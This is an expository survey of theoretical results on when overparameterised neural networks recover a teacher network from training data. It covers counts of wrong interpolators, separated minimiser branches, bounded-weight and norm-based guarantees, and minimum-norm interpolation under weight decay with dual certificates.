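A network can fit n labels with far fewer than n units. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *When Expressivity Meets Trainability*, prove that for smooth activations width 2n/d is enough with probability one. With d = 10, the 100-unit student can therefore fit 500 points, so it can fit 499 typical examples exactly and still differ from the true function elsewhere. A student with 500 units can fit 2,500 points, so the 2,401 examples that were enough for recovery with 100 units are no longer enough.

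For a particular teacher, we can raise the lower bound further with pairs of units that cancel. Suppose the teacher has m* units, none of them redundant, and m − m* is even.

1. Copy the teacher's units into the student. Arrange the remaining units in pairs with the same incoming weights and bias but opposite nonzero output weights. The student then computes the teacher's function.
2. The student now has (m + m*)/2 distinct units. Small changes to the weights of each one change the output in d + 2 independent ways.
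3. If n is less than (d + 2)(m + m*)/2, the n training equations are independent near this point for typical inputs. Their solutions form a surface of dimension r − n.
4. Near this point, the settings that still compute the teacher have only (d + 2)(m − m*)/2 dimensions, because each pair can only move together and rescale its two output weights. The solution surface has more dimensions than this, so it must also contain wrong interpolators.

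This count follows from a lemma of Luo and colleagues, with one input dimension added for the biases. For the 100-unit student, wrong interpolators remain at 659 examples if the teacher has 10 units, at 899 if it has 50, and at 1,199 if it has 100. When the teacher is as wide as the student, 1,201 examples are enough, so the two bounds nearly meet.

### An example in which the inputs decide

For narrower teachers, the two bounds leave a gap where the outcome can depend on the inputs. Luo and colleagues use a small example that we can work out by hand. The inputs are two-dimensional, the student a₁exp(w₁ · x) + a₂exp(w₂ · x) has six weights, and the teacher is a single unit ā·exp(w̄ · x).

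After we divide both networks by the teacher, the student is right at x exactly when

p·exp(u · x) + q·exp(v · x) = 1

for some numbers p and q and vectors u and v. Unless the student equals the teacher everywhere, any solutions of this equation form a convex curve, a line or two parallel lines. Four inputs cannot all lie on such a set if one of them is strictly inside the triangle formed by the other three. Four inputs of this kind leave the teacher as the only interpolator, even though the student has six weights.

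If the four inputs are instead the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), the student

ā·exp(w̄ · x)·cosh(x₁)/cosh(1)

fits them all. It needs only two units, since cosh(x₁) is the average of exp(x₁) and exp(−x₁), and it is wrong wherever x₁ is not 1 or −1. Small movements of the inputs do not change either outcome, so four random inputs can go either way.

Luo and colleagues expect no wrong minimisers in this case with six or more training examples, but their theorem requires seven, and six can be too few. If all six inputs lie on the curve exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) = 1, then a student equal to the teacher multiplied by exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) fits the data. For typical positions on the curve, a slightly adjusted version of this student still fits if the inputs move slightly.

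### Branches of perfect minimisers

Even while wrong minimisers exist, they may be far from the weights that reproduce the teacher. In the exponential example, those weights form three sets, which Luo and colleagues call branches:

- Both units have the teacher's vector w̄, and their output weights add up to ā. This branch is a line, with one free number.
- The first unit is a copy of the teacher. The second has output weight zero and any incoming vector, which leaves two free numbers.
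- The same with the two units swapped.

A branch is separated when almost every point on it has a neighbourhood without wrong minimisers. For generic inputs, each example lowers the dimension of the set of wrong minimisers by at least one, so with n examples that set has dimension at most 6 − n. If 6 − n is no larger than the dimension of a branch, wrong minimisers can approach only a thin part of that branch. The line is therefore separated with five or more examples, and the two planes with four or more.

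In general, suppose that the student has m units without biases and that k different incoming vectors appear on the branch. The branch is then separated from

k + (m + m* − k)d

examples on. When the student is wider than the teacher, this is always less than the number of weights, m(d + 1). The threshold is lowest when every surplus unit has its own incoming vector and output weight zero, and highest when every surplus unit duplicates one of the teacher's. With biases, we replace d by d + 1. For a ten-unit teacher and the 100-unit student, the thresholds then range from 210 to 1,110 examples. At 300 examples, for instance, some branches are separated although wrong minimisers exist elsewhere.

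These formulas assume that units with different incoming vectors compute linearly independent functions. This is true of the exponential but not of plain tanh, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Luo and colleagues note that independence still holds for tanh if no two vectors are opposite. Allowing sign flips adds further branches.

Luo and colleagues also prove that gradient flow starting close enough to a separated branch typically ends on it, and so recovers the teacher exactly. Convergence is exponential near typical points on the two planes, where the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves the branch. On the line, the two incoming vectors can move in opposite directions so that their first-order effects cancel, which makes the loss much flatter and training typically slower. For gradient descent with steps of finite size, the stability of a minimum also matters, and Chemnitz and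 colleagues discuss this as a possible reason why training reaches some interpolators more often than others.

None of this establishes that training from an ordinary random start gets close to a separated branch.

### The optimistic sample size

*Optimistic Estimate Uncovers the Potential of Nonlinear Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines an optimistic sample size which, unlike separation thresholds, does not grow with the width of the student for two-layer tanh networks. At any setting of the weights that reproduces the teacher, the derivative of the student's output with respect to each weight is a function of x. The rank at that setting is the number of linearly independent functions among these derivatives, and the optimistic sample size is the smallest rank over all such settings.

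Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Local Linear Recovery Guarantee of Deep Neural Networks at Overparameterization*, prove a recovery guarantee at this sample size for a linear approximation of the student. They take the first-order approximation at a parameter setting that reproduces the teacher, which gives the teacher plus any linear combination of the derivative functions. Because this model is linear, the teacher is its only interpolator once the examples give as many independent equations as there are independent derivative functions. At the best setting, this first becomes possible when n equals the optimistic sample size, and for analytic networks almost every choice of that many inputs then works.

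For a two-layer tanh student, the best setting copies the teacher's units and sets every spare unit's weights to zero. The derivative with respect to a spare unit's output weight is then tanh(0) = 0, and the derivatives with respect to its incoming weights and bias are zero because they are multiplied by the output weight. Only the weights copied from the teacher contribute, so the optimistic sample size is m*(d + 1), or m*(d + 2) with biases. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that the optimistic sample size is at most the number of weights in any narrower network that computes the same function.

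For a ten-unit teacher and a 100-unit student with d = 10 and biases, the numbers compare as follows.

| Examples | What holds for typical inputs |
|---|---|
| 120 | The linearised student recovers the teacher at the best setting |
| 210 | Some branches are separated from wrong minimisers |
| 659 | Wrong minimisers still exist |
| 1,201 | Every minimiser equals this teacher |
| 2,401 | Every minimiser equals the teacher, for all teachers with up to 100 units |

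The guarantee at 120 examples is local and does not cover every global minimiser. It does not even exclude wrong minimisers next to the teacher. One of the examples in the 2023 paper makes this easy to see. The student is

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂θ₃x₂

and the teacher is 1 + x₁. At θ₂ = θ₃ = 0, the derivatives with respect to θ₂ and θ₃ are both zero, so only the functions 1 and x₁ remain and the optimistic sample size is 2. But the student can compute every linear function with a constant term, and two examples cannot determine three coefficients. If θ₂ and θ₃ are small but nonzero, small changes to θ₀ and θ₁ usually restore the fit, which gives wrong interpolators arbitrarily close to the teacher. Linearising the student hides them, because their error depends on the product θ₂θ₃.

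Gradient descent can still avoid them. Zhang and colleagues (2023) started from random weights with variance 10⁻⁸ and, averaging over 100 runs, found that two examples were enough to recover 1 + x₁. The ordinary linear model with three coefficients needed three examples. The gradient for θ₂ is proportional to θ₃, and the gradient for θ₃ is proportional to θ₂, so when both start near zero they barely change while θ₀ and θ₁ fit the data.

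They also trained tanh networks with biases on a three-unit teacher with five-dimensional inputs, for which the optimistic sample size is 21. The students had 3, 9, 30, 102 or 300 units, so the widest had 2,100 weights, and the training sets had between 1 and 63 examples. At every width, the students needed about 21 examples to reach a low test error. The widest student can fit any labels at 300 points, so it had wrong interpolators at every sample size in the experiment, but training did not lead to them once there were more than about 21 examples.

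The experiments used favourable conditions, with initial weights of variance 10⁻²⁰ and a learning rate tuned in each setting for better generalisation. The results therefore indicate what well-tuned training can achieve. The 2023 paper states explicitly that its theory does not guarantee recovery in practice.

The size of the initial weights mattered in another of its experiments, in which a product of two 4-by-4 matrices had to fill in the missing entries of a third. For a target of rank one, the optimistic sample size is 7 of the 16 entries. Training from tiny weights recovered the target from that many, but training from large weights needed many more. Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspect that recovery in neural networks is related to condensation, in which the incoming weights of many units gather around a few directions during training, so that a wide network behaves like a narrow one.

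## Networks of any width with bounded weights: every solution is approximately right

For tanh and ReLU students of unlimited width, no number of examples guarantees recovery, because a wider student can always fit one more point. The wrong solutions in those arguments rely on steep units or large output weights. Emschwiller and colleagues limit the size of the weights instead of the width. They prove that, with enough examples, every interpolator then has a population risk of at most ε. The number of examples needed depends on d, ε and the number of hidden layers, but not on the width.

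In their Theorem 3.4, the absolute values of the weights entering each hidden unit sum to at most 1 in both teacher and student, and so do those of the output weights. Any other constant would work. The networks have the same number of hidden layers and no biases, although the argument would also hold with biases that count towards the limit. The coordinates of an input are independent draws from one non-constant distribution on [−1, 1]. The activation can be ReLU, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or another function that is similarly well behaved on this interval.

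### Bounded networks are close to polynomials

Between −1 and 1, the quadratic 1/16 + z/2 + z²/2 differs from ReLU by at most 1/16. The weight limit keeps w · x in this range, so we can replace ReLU with the quadratic in every hidden unit. The absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 1, so this changes the network's output by at most 1/16. The result is a quadratic polynomial in x, which has 66 coefficients for d = 10, regardless of the network's width.

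Polynomials of higher degree come closer. An error of δ requires a degree of order 1/δ for ReLU, because it has a corner at zero, but only order log(1/δ) for the sigmoid, which is smooth. A limit of 1 is very restrictive for sigmoid networks. The sigmoid is nearly straight between −1 and 1, so every network with one hidden layer of sigmoids that satisfies the limit is within 0.005 of a linear function plus a constant.

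In a network with L hidden layers, we replace each activation with a polynomial whose error is at most δ/L. Later layers cannot magnify these errors because the weights are bounded and the activation's slope is at most 1. The total error is therefore at most δ. If these polynomials have degree p, the whole network becomes a polynomial of degree M = p^L.

### From the training inputs to fresh inputs

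Let g be the student's function minus the teacher's. It is zero at every training input, and the following steps show that it is small on average elsewhere.

1. Approximate each network by a polynomial of degree M with error at most δ. The difference q of the two polynomials is within 2δ of g everywhere, so |q| is at most 2δ at every training input.
2. Collect the coefficients of q in a vector v. The average of q² over fresh inputs is vᵀΣv, where Σ contains the average product of each pair of monomials. The average over the training inputs has the same form, with a matrix Σ̂ computed from the data.
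3. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is at least a constant divided by the number of monomials, so q² cannot be tiny on average unless its coefficients are small. With enough examples, Σ̂ is close enough to Σ that, for every polynomial of degree M at once, the average of q² over fresh inputs is at most twice its average over the training inputs.
4. The average of q² over fresh inputs is therefore at most 8δ². Since g is within 2δ of q, the population risk is below 24δ², and δ = √(ε/24) makes it at most ε.

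The eigenvalue bound in step 3 is the main technical part of the work by Emschwiller and colleagues. Because the coordinates are independent, products of one-variable orthogonal polynomials form a basis in which Σ becomes the identity matrix. They then prove the bound by controlling the change of basis back to ordinary monomials.

The original proof is longer and uses a third function, the polynomial that best fits the training data in the least-squares sense. Teacher and student produce the same labels, so they share this polynomial, and the proof bounds each network's distance to it. For the student, this bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality for sums of independent errors, which requires the student to be chosen before the inputs are drawn, but a trained student depends on the inputs. The steps above avoid this gap because their only random part, step 3, holds for all polynomials of degree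 M at once. The sample size has the same form in both proofs.

### The sample sizes

Theorem 3.4 requires at least d^(96M) examples, times factors that depend on ε, M and the input distribution. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, the paper's introduction gives two exponents, 1/ε and 1/√ε, but the theorem supports 1/√ε. Since ε bounds a squared error, the outputs need to agree only to within about √ε, and approximating ReLU that closely takes a polynomial of degree about 1/√ε. For fixed ε and growing d, the required number of examples is d raised to the following powers, where c is a constant.

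| Activation | One hidden layer | L hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | c/√ε | (cL/√ε)^L |
| Sigmoid | c log(1/ε) | (c log(L/ε))^L |

The constants make these numbers enormous. For ε = 0.01 and one hidden layer of ReLU units, a polynomial of degree 6 is accurate enough. In ten variables it has 8,008 coefficients, but the theorem requires more than 10⁵⁷⁶ examples. With two hidden layers, the degree rises to 144 and the exponent to 13,824. Emschwiller and colleagues concede that the dependence on depth is poor.

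### Why bounded students cannot fit everything

The capacity test requires a student that can take any value at a fresh point x₀ while fitting the training data, which a student with bounded weights cannot do. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, changing each input coordinate by at most h changes the output by at most h, so the student cannot be far wrong near a training input.

A narrow ReLU bump of height c and half-thickness h needs output weights c/h, −2c/h and c/h, whose absolute values sum to 4c/h. The weight limit therefore forces c to be at most h/4, so a bump thin enough to miss all the training inputs must be very low. A wider student can add more bumps, but the same limit applies to their total output weight.

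### The weight limit is a limit on the norm

Emschwiller and colleagues present their theorem as an alternative to the explanation that training prefers solutions with small weights. They point out that every hidden unit can have incoming weights of norm one, so the total norm grows with the width while the population risk stays small.

For ReLU networks, this growth comes only from how one scales the weights. Rescaling can give a unit with output weight a an output weight of size √|a| and incoming weights of norm at most √|a|, so its squared weights sum to at most 2|a|. The squared weights of the whole network then sum to at most 2, at any width. So with one hidden layer, every ReLU student covered by the theorem computes a function that small weights can also produce. Still, the theorem makes it unnecessary to find the smallest-norm interpolator, since every interpolator within the limit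 is approximately right.

Guarantees that depend on the norm and not the width are also much older. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2021), in *Self-Regularity of Non-Negative Output Weights for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, restate one that Bartlett proved in 1998. It concerns how many points a class of networks can shatter at scale γ, meaning that for some reference value at each point, the networks can go at least γ above or below these values in every combination. If the absolute output weights sum to at most A and the activation is increasing and bounded, this number is at most of order

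(A²d/γ²) · log(A/γ)

for any width and any incoming weights. This is like the capacity test, but with a minimum size for the error.

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) uses a related measure, Rademacher complexity. If each training input is given a random sign, this is the correlation with those signs that the best function in a class achieves, on average. For one hidden layer of ReLU units under the limits of Theorem 3.4, a standard calculation goes as follows.

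1. The absolute output weights sum to at most 1, so a network cannot correlate better with the signs than its best single unit, up to a change of sign. This removes the width from the calculation.
2. Replacing that unit's ReLU with the identity reduces the correlation by at most a factor of two.
3. The absolute incoming weights also sum to at most 1, so the best linear function uses a single coordinate. Among d coordinates, the best average correlation with random signs is at most √(2 log(2d)/n).
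4. Passing from outputs to squared errors adds only a constant factor. The gap between population risk and training error is therefore at most of order √(log d/n) for all such networks at once.

An interpolator thus has population risk at most ε once n is of order log d/ε². With the constants included, about 20 million examples are enough for this to hold with 95% probability when d = 10 and ε = 0.01, which is still a large number but far smaller than 10⁵⁷⁶.

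The comparison is similar for deeper networks. *Understanding Weight Normalized Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Xu and Wang, 2018) limits the absolute weights entering each unit, as Theorem 3.4 does, and obtains a generalisation bound that depends on the architecture only through the square root of the depth. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) instead limits the norm of each layer's weight matrix and, under some further assumptions, removes the dependence on both width and depth. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) removes a remaining factor of the square root of the depth in most cases.

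All these results require that a student with small weights can fit the data, which can depend on the student's depth. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) study ReLU networks of unlimited width with a limit on the sum of squared weights. They find functions that networks of depth three can learn from a number of examples polynomial in d, but that networks of depth two, which have one hidden layer, need exponentially many examples to learn.

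### When fitting the data bounds the weights

Theorem 3.4 assumes that the student's weights are within the limit, which one can check only after training. Gamarnik and colleagues emphasise this drawback of norm-based guarantees. When there is one hidden layer and no output weight is negative, however, the data alone impose a limit, regardless of the training method.

Emschwiller and colleagues prove the first version, for activations such as ReLU and inputs whose coordinates have a density bounded away from zero. Scale each incoming weight vector to length 1/√d. Once n exceeds d^(3d) and d is large enough, then with high probability every ReLU interpolator has output weights that sum to at most 4d² times the teacher's sum. The argument has three steps:

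1. With this many examples, some training input lies within 1/(4d) of each of the 2d points that have one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and the rest zero.
2. Every incoming weight vector has a coordinate of size at least 1/d, so every hidden unit outputs at least 1/(2d) on one of these 2d inputs.
3. Nonnegative terms cannot cancel, and no label exceeds the sum of the teacher's output weights. Adding up the student's outputs over the 2d inputs gives the bound.

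For d = 10, this requires 10³⁰ examples. The step from bounded weights to low population risk requires even more, because output weights of order d² magnify any error in approximating the units. For ReLU, the number of examples is of order exp(d² log d/√ε), up to constants in the exponent.

The 2021 paper by Gamarnik and colleagues reduces the first number to order d log d by averaging over the whole training set instead of waiting for inputs near particular points. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and the incoming weight vectors have length one, a ReLU unit outputs 1/√(2π), about 0.4, on average. For any one direction, the chance that the average over the n training inputs is less than half of this is exponentially small in n. A finite grid of directions, whose size grows roughly like d^(d/2), covers all the others closely enough that order d log d examples ensure an average output of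 at least 0.1 for every possible unit. If the output weights sum to A, the student's average output is therefore at least A/10. This output must equal the average label, so A is at most ten times the average label. The theorem allows for chance variation in the labels and bounds A by about 20 times the expected absolute label.

This holds at any width and for labels that don't come from a teacher, and a small training error is enough. Combined with Bartlett's result, it also bounds the test error. For a fixed accuracy, the required numbers of examples have the following orders.

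| Activation | To bound the output weights | To bound the test error |
|---|---|---|
| Step function (0 or 1) | d log d | d (log d)² |
| Sigmoid, incoming weights at most polynomial in d | d log d | d (log d)² |
| ReLU | d log d | d⁶ (log d)³ |

The power is high for ReLU because Bartlett's result applies only to bounded activations. Gamarnik and colleagues therefore cap the ReLU and rescale the weights, which makes the bound on the output weights grow like √d. The calculation with random signs works without the cap and would give about d².

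Both papers explain why the output weights must be nonnegative. A pair of units that cancel, with output weights ν and −ν, adds 2ν to the sum of absolute output weights. This breaks the bound on the weights, although the student is still exactly right. The ReLU bump is a more serious counterexample, because it changes the function and needs a negative output weight. With nonnegative output weights, a ReLU network can compute only convex functions, and a bump on a flat stretch is not convex. Positivity excludes wrong solutions here much as it did for quadratic networks with a narrow teacher.

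For these networks, a small norm still explains the low test error, but fitting the data keeps the norm small, so training does not need a bias towards small norms. The argument fails for ordinary trained networks, whose output weights have both signs, and for deeper networks even when their output weights are nonnegative. Gamarnik and colleagues note that positive and negative weights in an inner layer can nearly cancel, leaving the last hidden units with outputs just above zero. Those units can then have huge output weights without making the network's output large.

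### Degree-two polynomials on images

Emschwiller and colleagues also tested polynomial regression as a learning method, because their proof relies on it. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), which each have 60,000 training images of 784 pixels in ten classes. They fitted one degree-two polynomial per class and predicted the class whose polynomial gave the largest value.

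They used only products of pixels that fit in a 3-by-3 window. They report 18,740 features, which matches the total if every product of two different pixels is counted twice. Without the duplicates, there would be 10,154 features. They fitted the polynomials separately to 50 random batches of 1,000 images and averaged the coefficients.

| Dataset | Polynomial regression | Best published result at the time |
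|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.94% | 99.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.11% | 96.35% |

For a closer comparison, they trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, for about the same time, just under half an hour. They put its advantage at about 3%. If this means three percentage points on MNIST, the polynomials made nearly four times as many errors as the network. The polynomials did better on MNIST when the test images had random noise with a standard deviation above 0.3 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1) or a black patch covering more than about 7% of the image. On Fashion-MNIST, they also did better with strong noise, but worse with patches of every size.

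These accuracies suggest that degree-two polynomials capture much of what is needed to classify simple images. They do not test Theorem 3.4, because no teacher network produced the labels, neighbouring pixels are far from independent, and the experiment did not compare different interpolators. Each batch also had far fewer images than features, so least squares had infinitely many solutions. Many solvers then return the solution with the smallest norm. If the solver used here did so, the results would depend on the kind of selection that the theorem was meant to make unnecessary.

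Emschwiller and colleagues suggest that, in theory, polynomial regression is no less powerful than neural networks. Their theorem gives both methods similar guarantees, but networks can need far fewer examples, as the bound of order log d/ε² indicates. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) cites a lower bound for kernel methods, which fit linear combinations of fixed features. If the kernel treats all directions alike, learning polynomials of degree k takes about d^k examples, even when the true function depends on only a few directions. Ordinary regression on all monomials has a similar problem because it has to determine every coefficient.

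Comparing a trained network with the polynomial is a more direct test. *Understanding neural network sample complexity* (Emschwiller, 2020) reports experiments in which the weights of networks trained with SGD reached the optimal polynomial-regression weights.

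## ReLU networks trained with weight decay: recovering a small number of planted units

With a fixed limit on the weights, every ReLU interpolator approximates the true function. Recovering it exactly requires a rule for choosing among interpolators, and the most studied rule is weight decay. Weight decay can select the teacher network when the teacher has only a few units, called planted units.

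### Why training error is not enough

In one dimension, we can write the three-unit bump described earlier as

(c/h)·[max(x − s + h, 0) − 2 max(x − s, 0) + max(x − s − h, 0)]

The bump has height c at s and is zero outside the interval from s − h to s + h. Suppose the teacher is max(x, 0) and the training inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2. A bump with s = 0 and h = 1 is zero at all four inputs, so adding it to the teacher gives an interpolator for every c. If fresh inputs are uniform between −3 and 3, this interpolator has population risk c²/9, which grows without limit as c grows. As before, a narrower bump does the same for any larger training set.

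Three spare units are more than this example needs. At c = ½ the bump's middle unit cancels the teacher's unit, which leaves the two-unit student ½max(x + 1, 0) + ½max(x − 1, 0). The same trick works in higher dimensions. Replace a teacher unit max(w · x, 0) with

½max((w + v) · x, 0) + ½max((w − v) · x, 0)

where v is not parallel to w and is so small that no training input changes sides. The outputs on the training data stay the same, but the function changes near the boundary w · x = 0. One spare unit is therefore enough for a wrong interpolator at any sample size, unless training inputs lie exactly on the teacher's boundaries. With biases and three spare units, the bump covers that case too.

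Lin, Wang and Zhou (2021), in *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-Parameterized Deep ReLU Nets*, prove a similar result for deep networks without requiring the true function f* to be a network. With L ≥ 2 layers and at least 6L + (12d + 2)n weights, some interpolator is at least c/2 away from every f* that fits the data and has norm at least c, where c is a constant. For two layers, d = 10 and 1,000 examples, the threshold is 122,012 weights. For example, a student with one very narrow bump per training input fits every label but is zero on almost all of the input space, so its distance from f* is nearly the norm of f*.

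Good minimisers exist alongside the bad ones. Lin and colleagues show that if f* has smoothness r, a deep enough network with N weights has an interpolator within a constant times N^(−r/d) of f* everywhere. N must exceed a constant times q^(−d), where q is half the smallest distance between two training inputs. When the student can represent the teacher, a good minimiser exists trivially, so the theorem matters for functions that no student computes exactly. It doesn't show how common the good minimisers are or how to find them.

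### What a unit costs under weight decay

Because rescaling a ReLU unit does not change its function, weight decay favours the cheapest scaling. Since ½(a² + ‖w‖²) is at least |a|‖w‖, with equality when |a| = ‖w‖, minimising half the sum of squared weights amounts to minimising

|a₁|‖w₁‖ + … + |aₘ|‖wₘ‖

If all incoming vectors have length one, this is the sum of the absolute output weights.

Penalties on absolute values tend to produce solutions with few nonzero terms. Suppose one unit outputs 1 on the only training example, another outputs 0.9, and the label is 1. Fitting the label with the smallest sum of absolute output weights uses only the first unit, whereas fitting it with the smallest sum of squared output weights uses both. With n examples, the outputs of more than n units on the training data are linearly dependent, so the output weights can change without affecting the fit. As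 they change along a line, the sum of their absolute values is linear until some weight reaches zero, so one can remove a unit without increasing this sum. Some minimum-norm interpolator therefore has at most n units, and *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (2026) gives a general form of this result.

As in quadratic networks, training leads to minimum-norm interpolators as weight decay tends to zero. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that the minimisers of the penalised loss stay bounded in this limit and can accumulate only at minimum-norm interpolators. The remaining question is whether the teacher is the only minimum-norm interpolator.

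### A tie in one dimension

Many analyses leave the biases out of the penalty. In one dimension, the minimum penalty for a unit a·max(wx + b, 0) is then |a||w|, the size of the slope change at its kink. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) identifies the minimum penalty for a function as its second-order total variation, the total absolute change in its slope.

The teacher is again max(x, 0), and the inputs are again −2, −1, 1 and 2. Any interpolator has average slope 0 between −2 and −1 and average slope 1 between 1 and 2, so its penalty is at least 1. The teacher attains this minimum, and so does every interpolator whose slope rises from 0 to 1 between −1 and 1 without ever falling. To fit the labels, the positions of the kinks only need to average to 0 when weighted by the change in slope at each kink.

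| Interpolator | Value at 0 | Cost, biases free | Cost, biases penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one kink at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal kinks at −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Equal kinks at −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (x + 1)²/4 between −1 and 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Teacher plus a bump of height 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.83 |

Weight decay rules out the tall bump but does not distinguish between the functions in the first four rows. A ReLU network would need infinitely many kinks to match the parabola exactly, so the parabola is a limit of ever wider networks.

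Adding an example at 0 with label 0 makes the teacher the only minimum-norm interpolator, because all the tied functions are convex and each is positive at 0 unless all its kinks are at 0. An extra example at 0.2 would not be enough, because the kinks could still spread out between −1 and 0.2.

Random inputs with a density never fall exactly on the kink, so with free biases this teacher is never the only minimum-norm solution. But once there are two inputs on each side of the kink, all minimum-norm solutions agree with the teacher except between the nearest input on each side. That gap is typically of order 1/n, which gives a population risk of order 1/n³.

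### Penalising the biases

A unit with its kink at τ has bias −wτ. If the penalty includes the bias, the unit adds |a||w|√(1 + τ²) to the penalty instead of |a||w|. In *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, Boursier and Flammarion (2023) prove that the minimum penalty needed to represent a one-dimensional function is then its total change in slope, with the change at each point x weighted by √(1 + x²). They assume that the network also has an unpenalised linear term.

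The factor √(1 + τ²) curves upwards, so splitting a kink into two with the same average position increases the norm. This is why the last column of the table has a single minimum. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the minimum-norm interpolator is unique for every one-dimensional training set. It also has the fewest possible kinks, unless six or more consecutive data points lie on a strictly convex or strictly concave curve, a case for which they give a counterexample.

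For a teacher with finitely many kinks, their lemmas imply exact recovery when each linear piece contains at least three training inputs. The minimum-norm interpolator must be straight across three aligned data points, so it agrees with the teacher there. Between two pieces, the total change in slope and its average position are fixed, and putting the whole change at one kink gives the smallest norm. No input has to lie on a kink, unlike when the biases are free.

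In an experiment with 200 hidden units, penalising the biases led to a function with two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. Without this penalty, the kinks scattered and one part of the function became almost smooth. Training from small initial weights gave few kinks with or without the penalty.

### Dual certificates

Exact-recovery proofs for networks with more inputs usually rely on a dual certificate, a function which proves that the teacher has the smallest norm. To construct one, give each training input xᵢ a number pᵢ, and for every incoming vector w of length one define

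η(w) = p₁ max(w · x₁, 0) + … + pₙ max(w · xₙ, 0)

Suppose that η(w) always lies between −1 and 1, and that it equals 1 at the teacher's units with positive output weights and −1 at those with negative ones. For any interpolator, the sum of the labels weighted by the pᵢ equals a₁η(w₁) + … + aₘη(wₘ), which is at most the norm |a₁| + … + |aₘ|. The two are equal for the teacher. The weighted sum is the same for every interpolator because they all fit the same labels, so none has a smaller norm than the teacher.

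If η reaches 1 or −1 only at the teacher's units, every minimum-norm interpolator uses only those units. If those units' outputs on the training data are also linearly independent, the labels determine the output weights. *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) uses these two properties to prove that the solution is unique, and studies when it is stable.

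In the one-dimensional example with free biases and an input at 0, we can take p = 1 at −1, p = −2 at 0 and p = 1 at 1. For a unit of slope 1 or −1 with its kink at τ, η is then 1 at τ = 0 and falls linearly to 0 at τ = −1 and τ = 1. This is the same bump as before, now as a function of the kink's position. Minimum-norm interpolators can therefore have kinks only at 0, and the teacher is the only such function that fits the labels. This argument works only with an input at 0, because η is piecewise linear in τ and has corners only at training inputs. When the penalty includes the biases, the limit on η is √(1 + τ²) instead of 1, and a straight line can touch this curve at a single point.

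### Neural isometry and the 2d threshold

Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model*, study exact recovery for networks without biases. They sort units by activation pattern, the set of training inputs on which a unit is active. Three inputs in two dimensions, for example, allow six patterns. Within one pattern, a unit's outputs on the training data are linear in its incoming weights. For a wide enough student, finding the minimum-norm interpolator then becomes a convex problem, with one or two vectors per pattern and the sum of their lengths as the objective to minimise.

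The "neural isometry" condition is a test on the training inputs. For the teacher max(w* · x, 0), let S be the set of training inputs on which the teacher is active and u be w* scaled to length one.

1. Add up the matrices xₖxₖᵀ over the inputs in S, and call the total B.
2. Give each input in S the number pₖ = xₖ · B⁻¹u, and give all other inputs 0. The sum of pₖxₖ over S is then u, which has length one.
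3. For every other activation pattern T, add up pₖxₖ over the inputs in both S and T. The condition requires each of these sums to be shorter than one.

This is a dual certificate with a particular choice of numbers. For several planted units, the condition has the same form but combines the matrices for all of them. The table lists what Wang and colleagues prove about random inputs. A normalised unit has its outputs on the training set rescaled to a trained length, a variant of batch normalisation.

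| Teacher | Student | Inputs | Enough examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ReLU units plus one linear unit | Gaussian | n > 2d |
| All linear teachers at once | ReLU units plus one linear unit | Random orthonormal columns | n > 7.613d |
| One normalised ReLU unit | Normalised ReLU units | Gaussian | n > 2d |
| Two normalised ReLU units, opposite or perpendicular | Normalised ReLU units | Gaussian | Only as n grows with d fixed |
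| One plain ReLU unit | Plain ReLU units | Gaussian | Only as n grows with d fixed |

The threshold for a normalised ReLU teacher is about 2d examples. About half of the Gaussian inputs activate the teacher, and each of those gives one of the d linear equations needed to determine w*, so fewer examples would not be enough. About 2d are sufficient because the normalised condition fails only if another activation pattern can reproduce the labels exactly, which no pattern can do when d or more inputs are active.

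For a linear teacher, the 2d threshold arises for a different reason. With fewer than 2d Gaussian inputs, some ReLU unit is very likely active on all of them and so behaves like a linear unit. If every label is nonnegative, the student max(w* · x, 0) fits the data with the same regularisation penalty as the teacher but is wrong on half of the space. Wang and colleagues prove failure below 2d only for teachers whose training labels are all nonnegative. A teacher chosen before the inputs produces such labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and they state that when the labels have both signs, recovery already succeeds between d and 2d examples. The sharp failure below 2d is therefore not typical of linear teachers.

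The result for a plain ReLU unit is weaker than the table suggests. It shows that the condition holds in the limit for each pattern at a fixed angle from the teacher's. But as n grows, other patterns come closer to the teacher's, and the lengths of their sums approach one. Any pattern that contains all of S has a sum of length exactly one, so the condition as stated fails whenever such a pattern exists. Recovery may still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the result does not guarantee recovery at any particular sample size.

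In experiments, Wang and colleagues varied d from 10 to 100 and n from 10 to 400, with five random data sets for each pair. For a linear teacher, recovery became reliable between 2d and 3d examples. With perpendicular normalised ReLU teachers, recovering two units took about 4d examples and recovering three took about 6d, which in both cases is about two examples per incoming weight of the teacher.

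These experiments solved a relaxed convex problem, in which a unit's activation pattern does not have to match its incoming weights. In that problem, an always-active unit ties with any linear teacher, so failure below 2d is expected. The linear-teacher runs also included only about max(n, 50) randomly chosen patterns. This leaves out most of the competing units and could make recovery look easier than it is.

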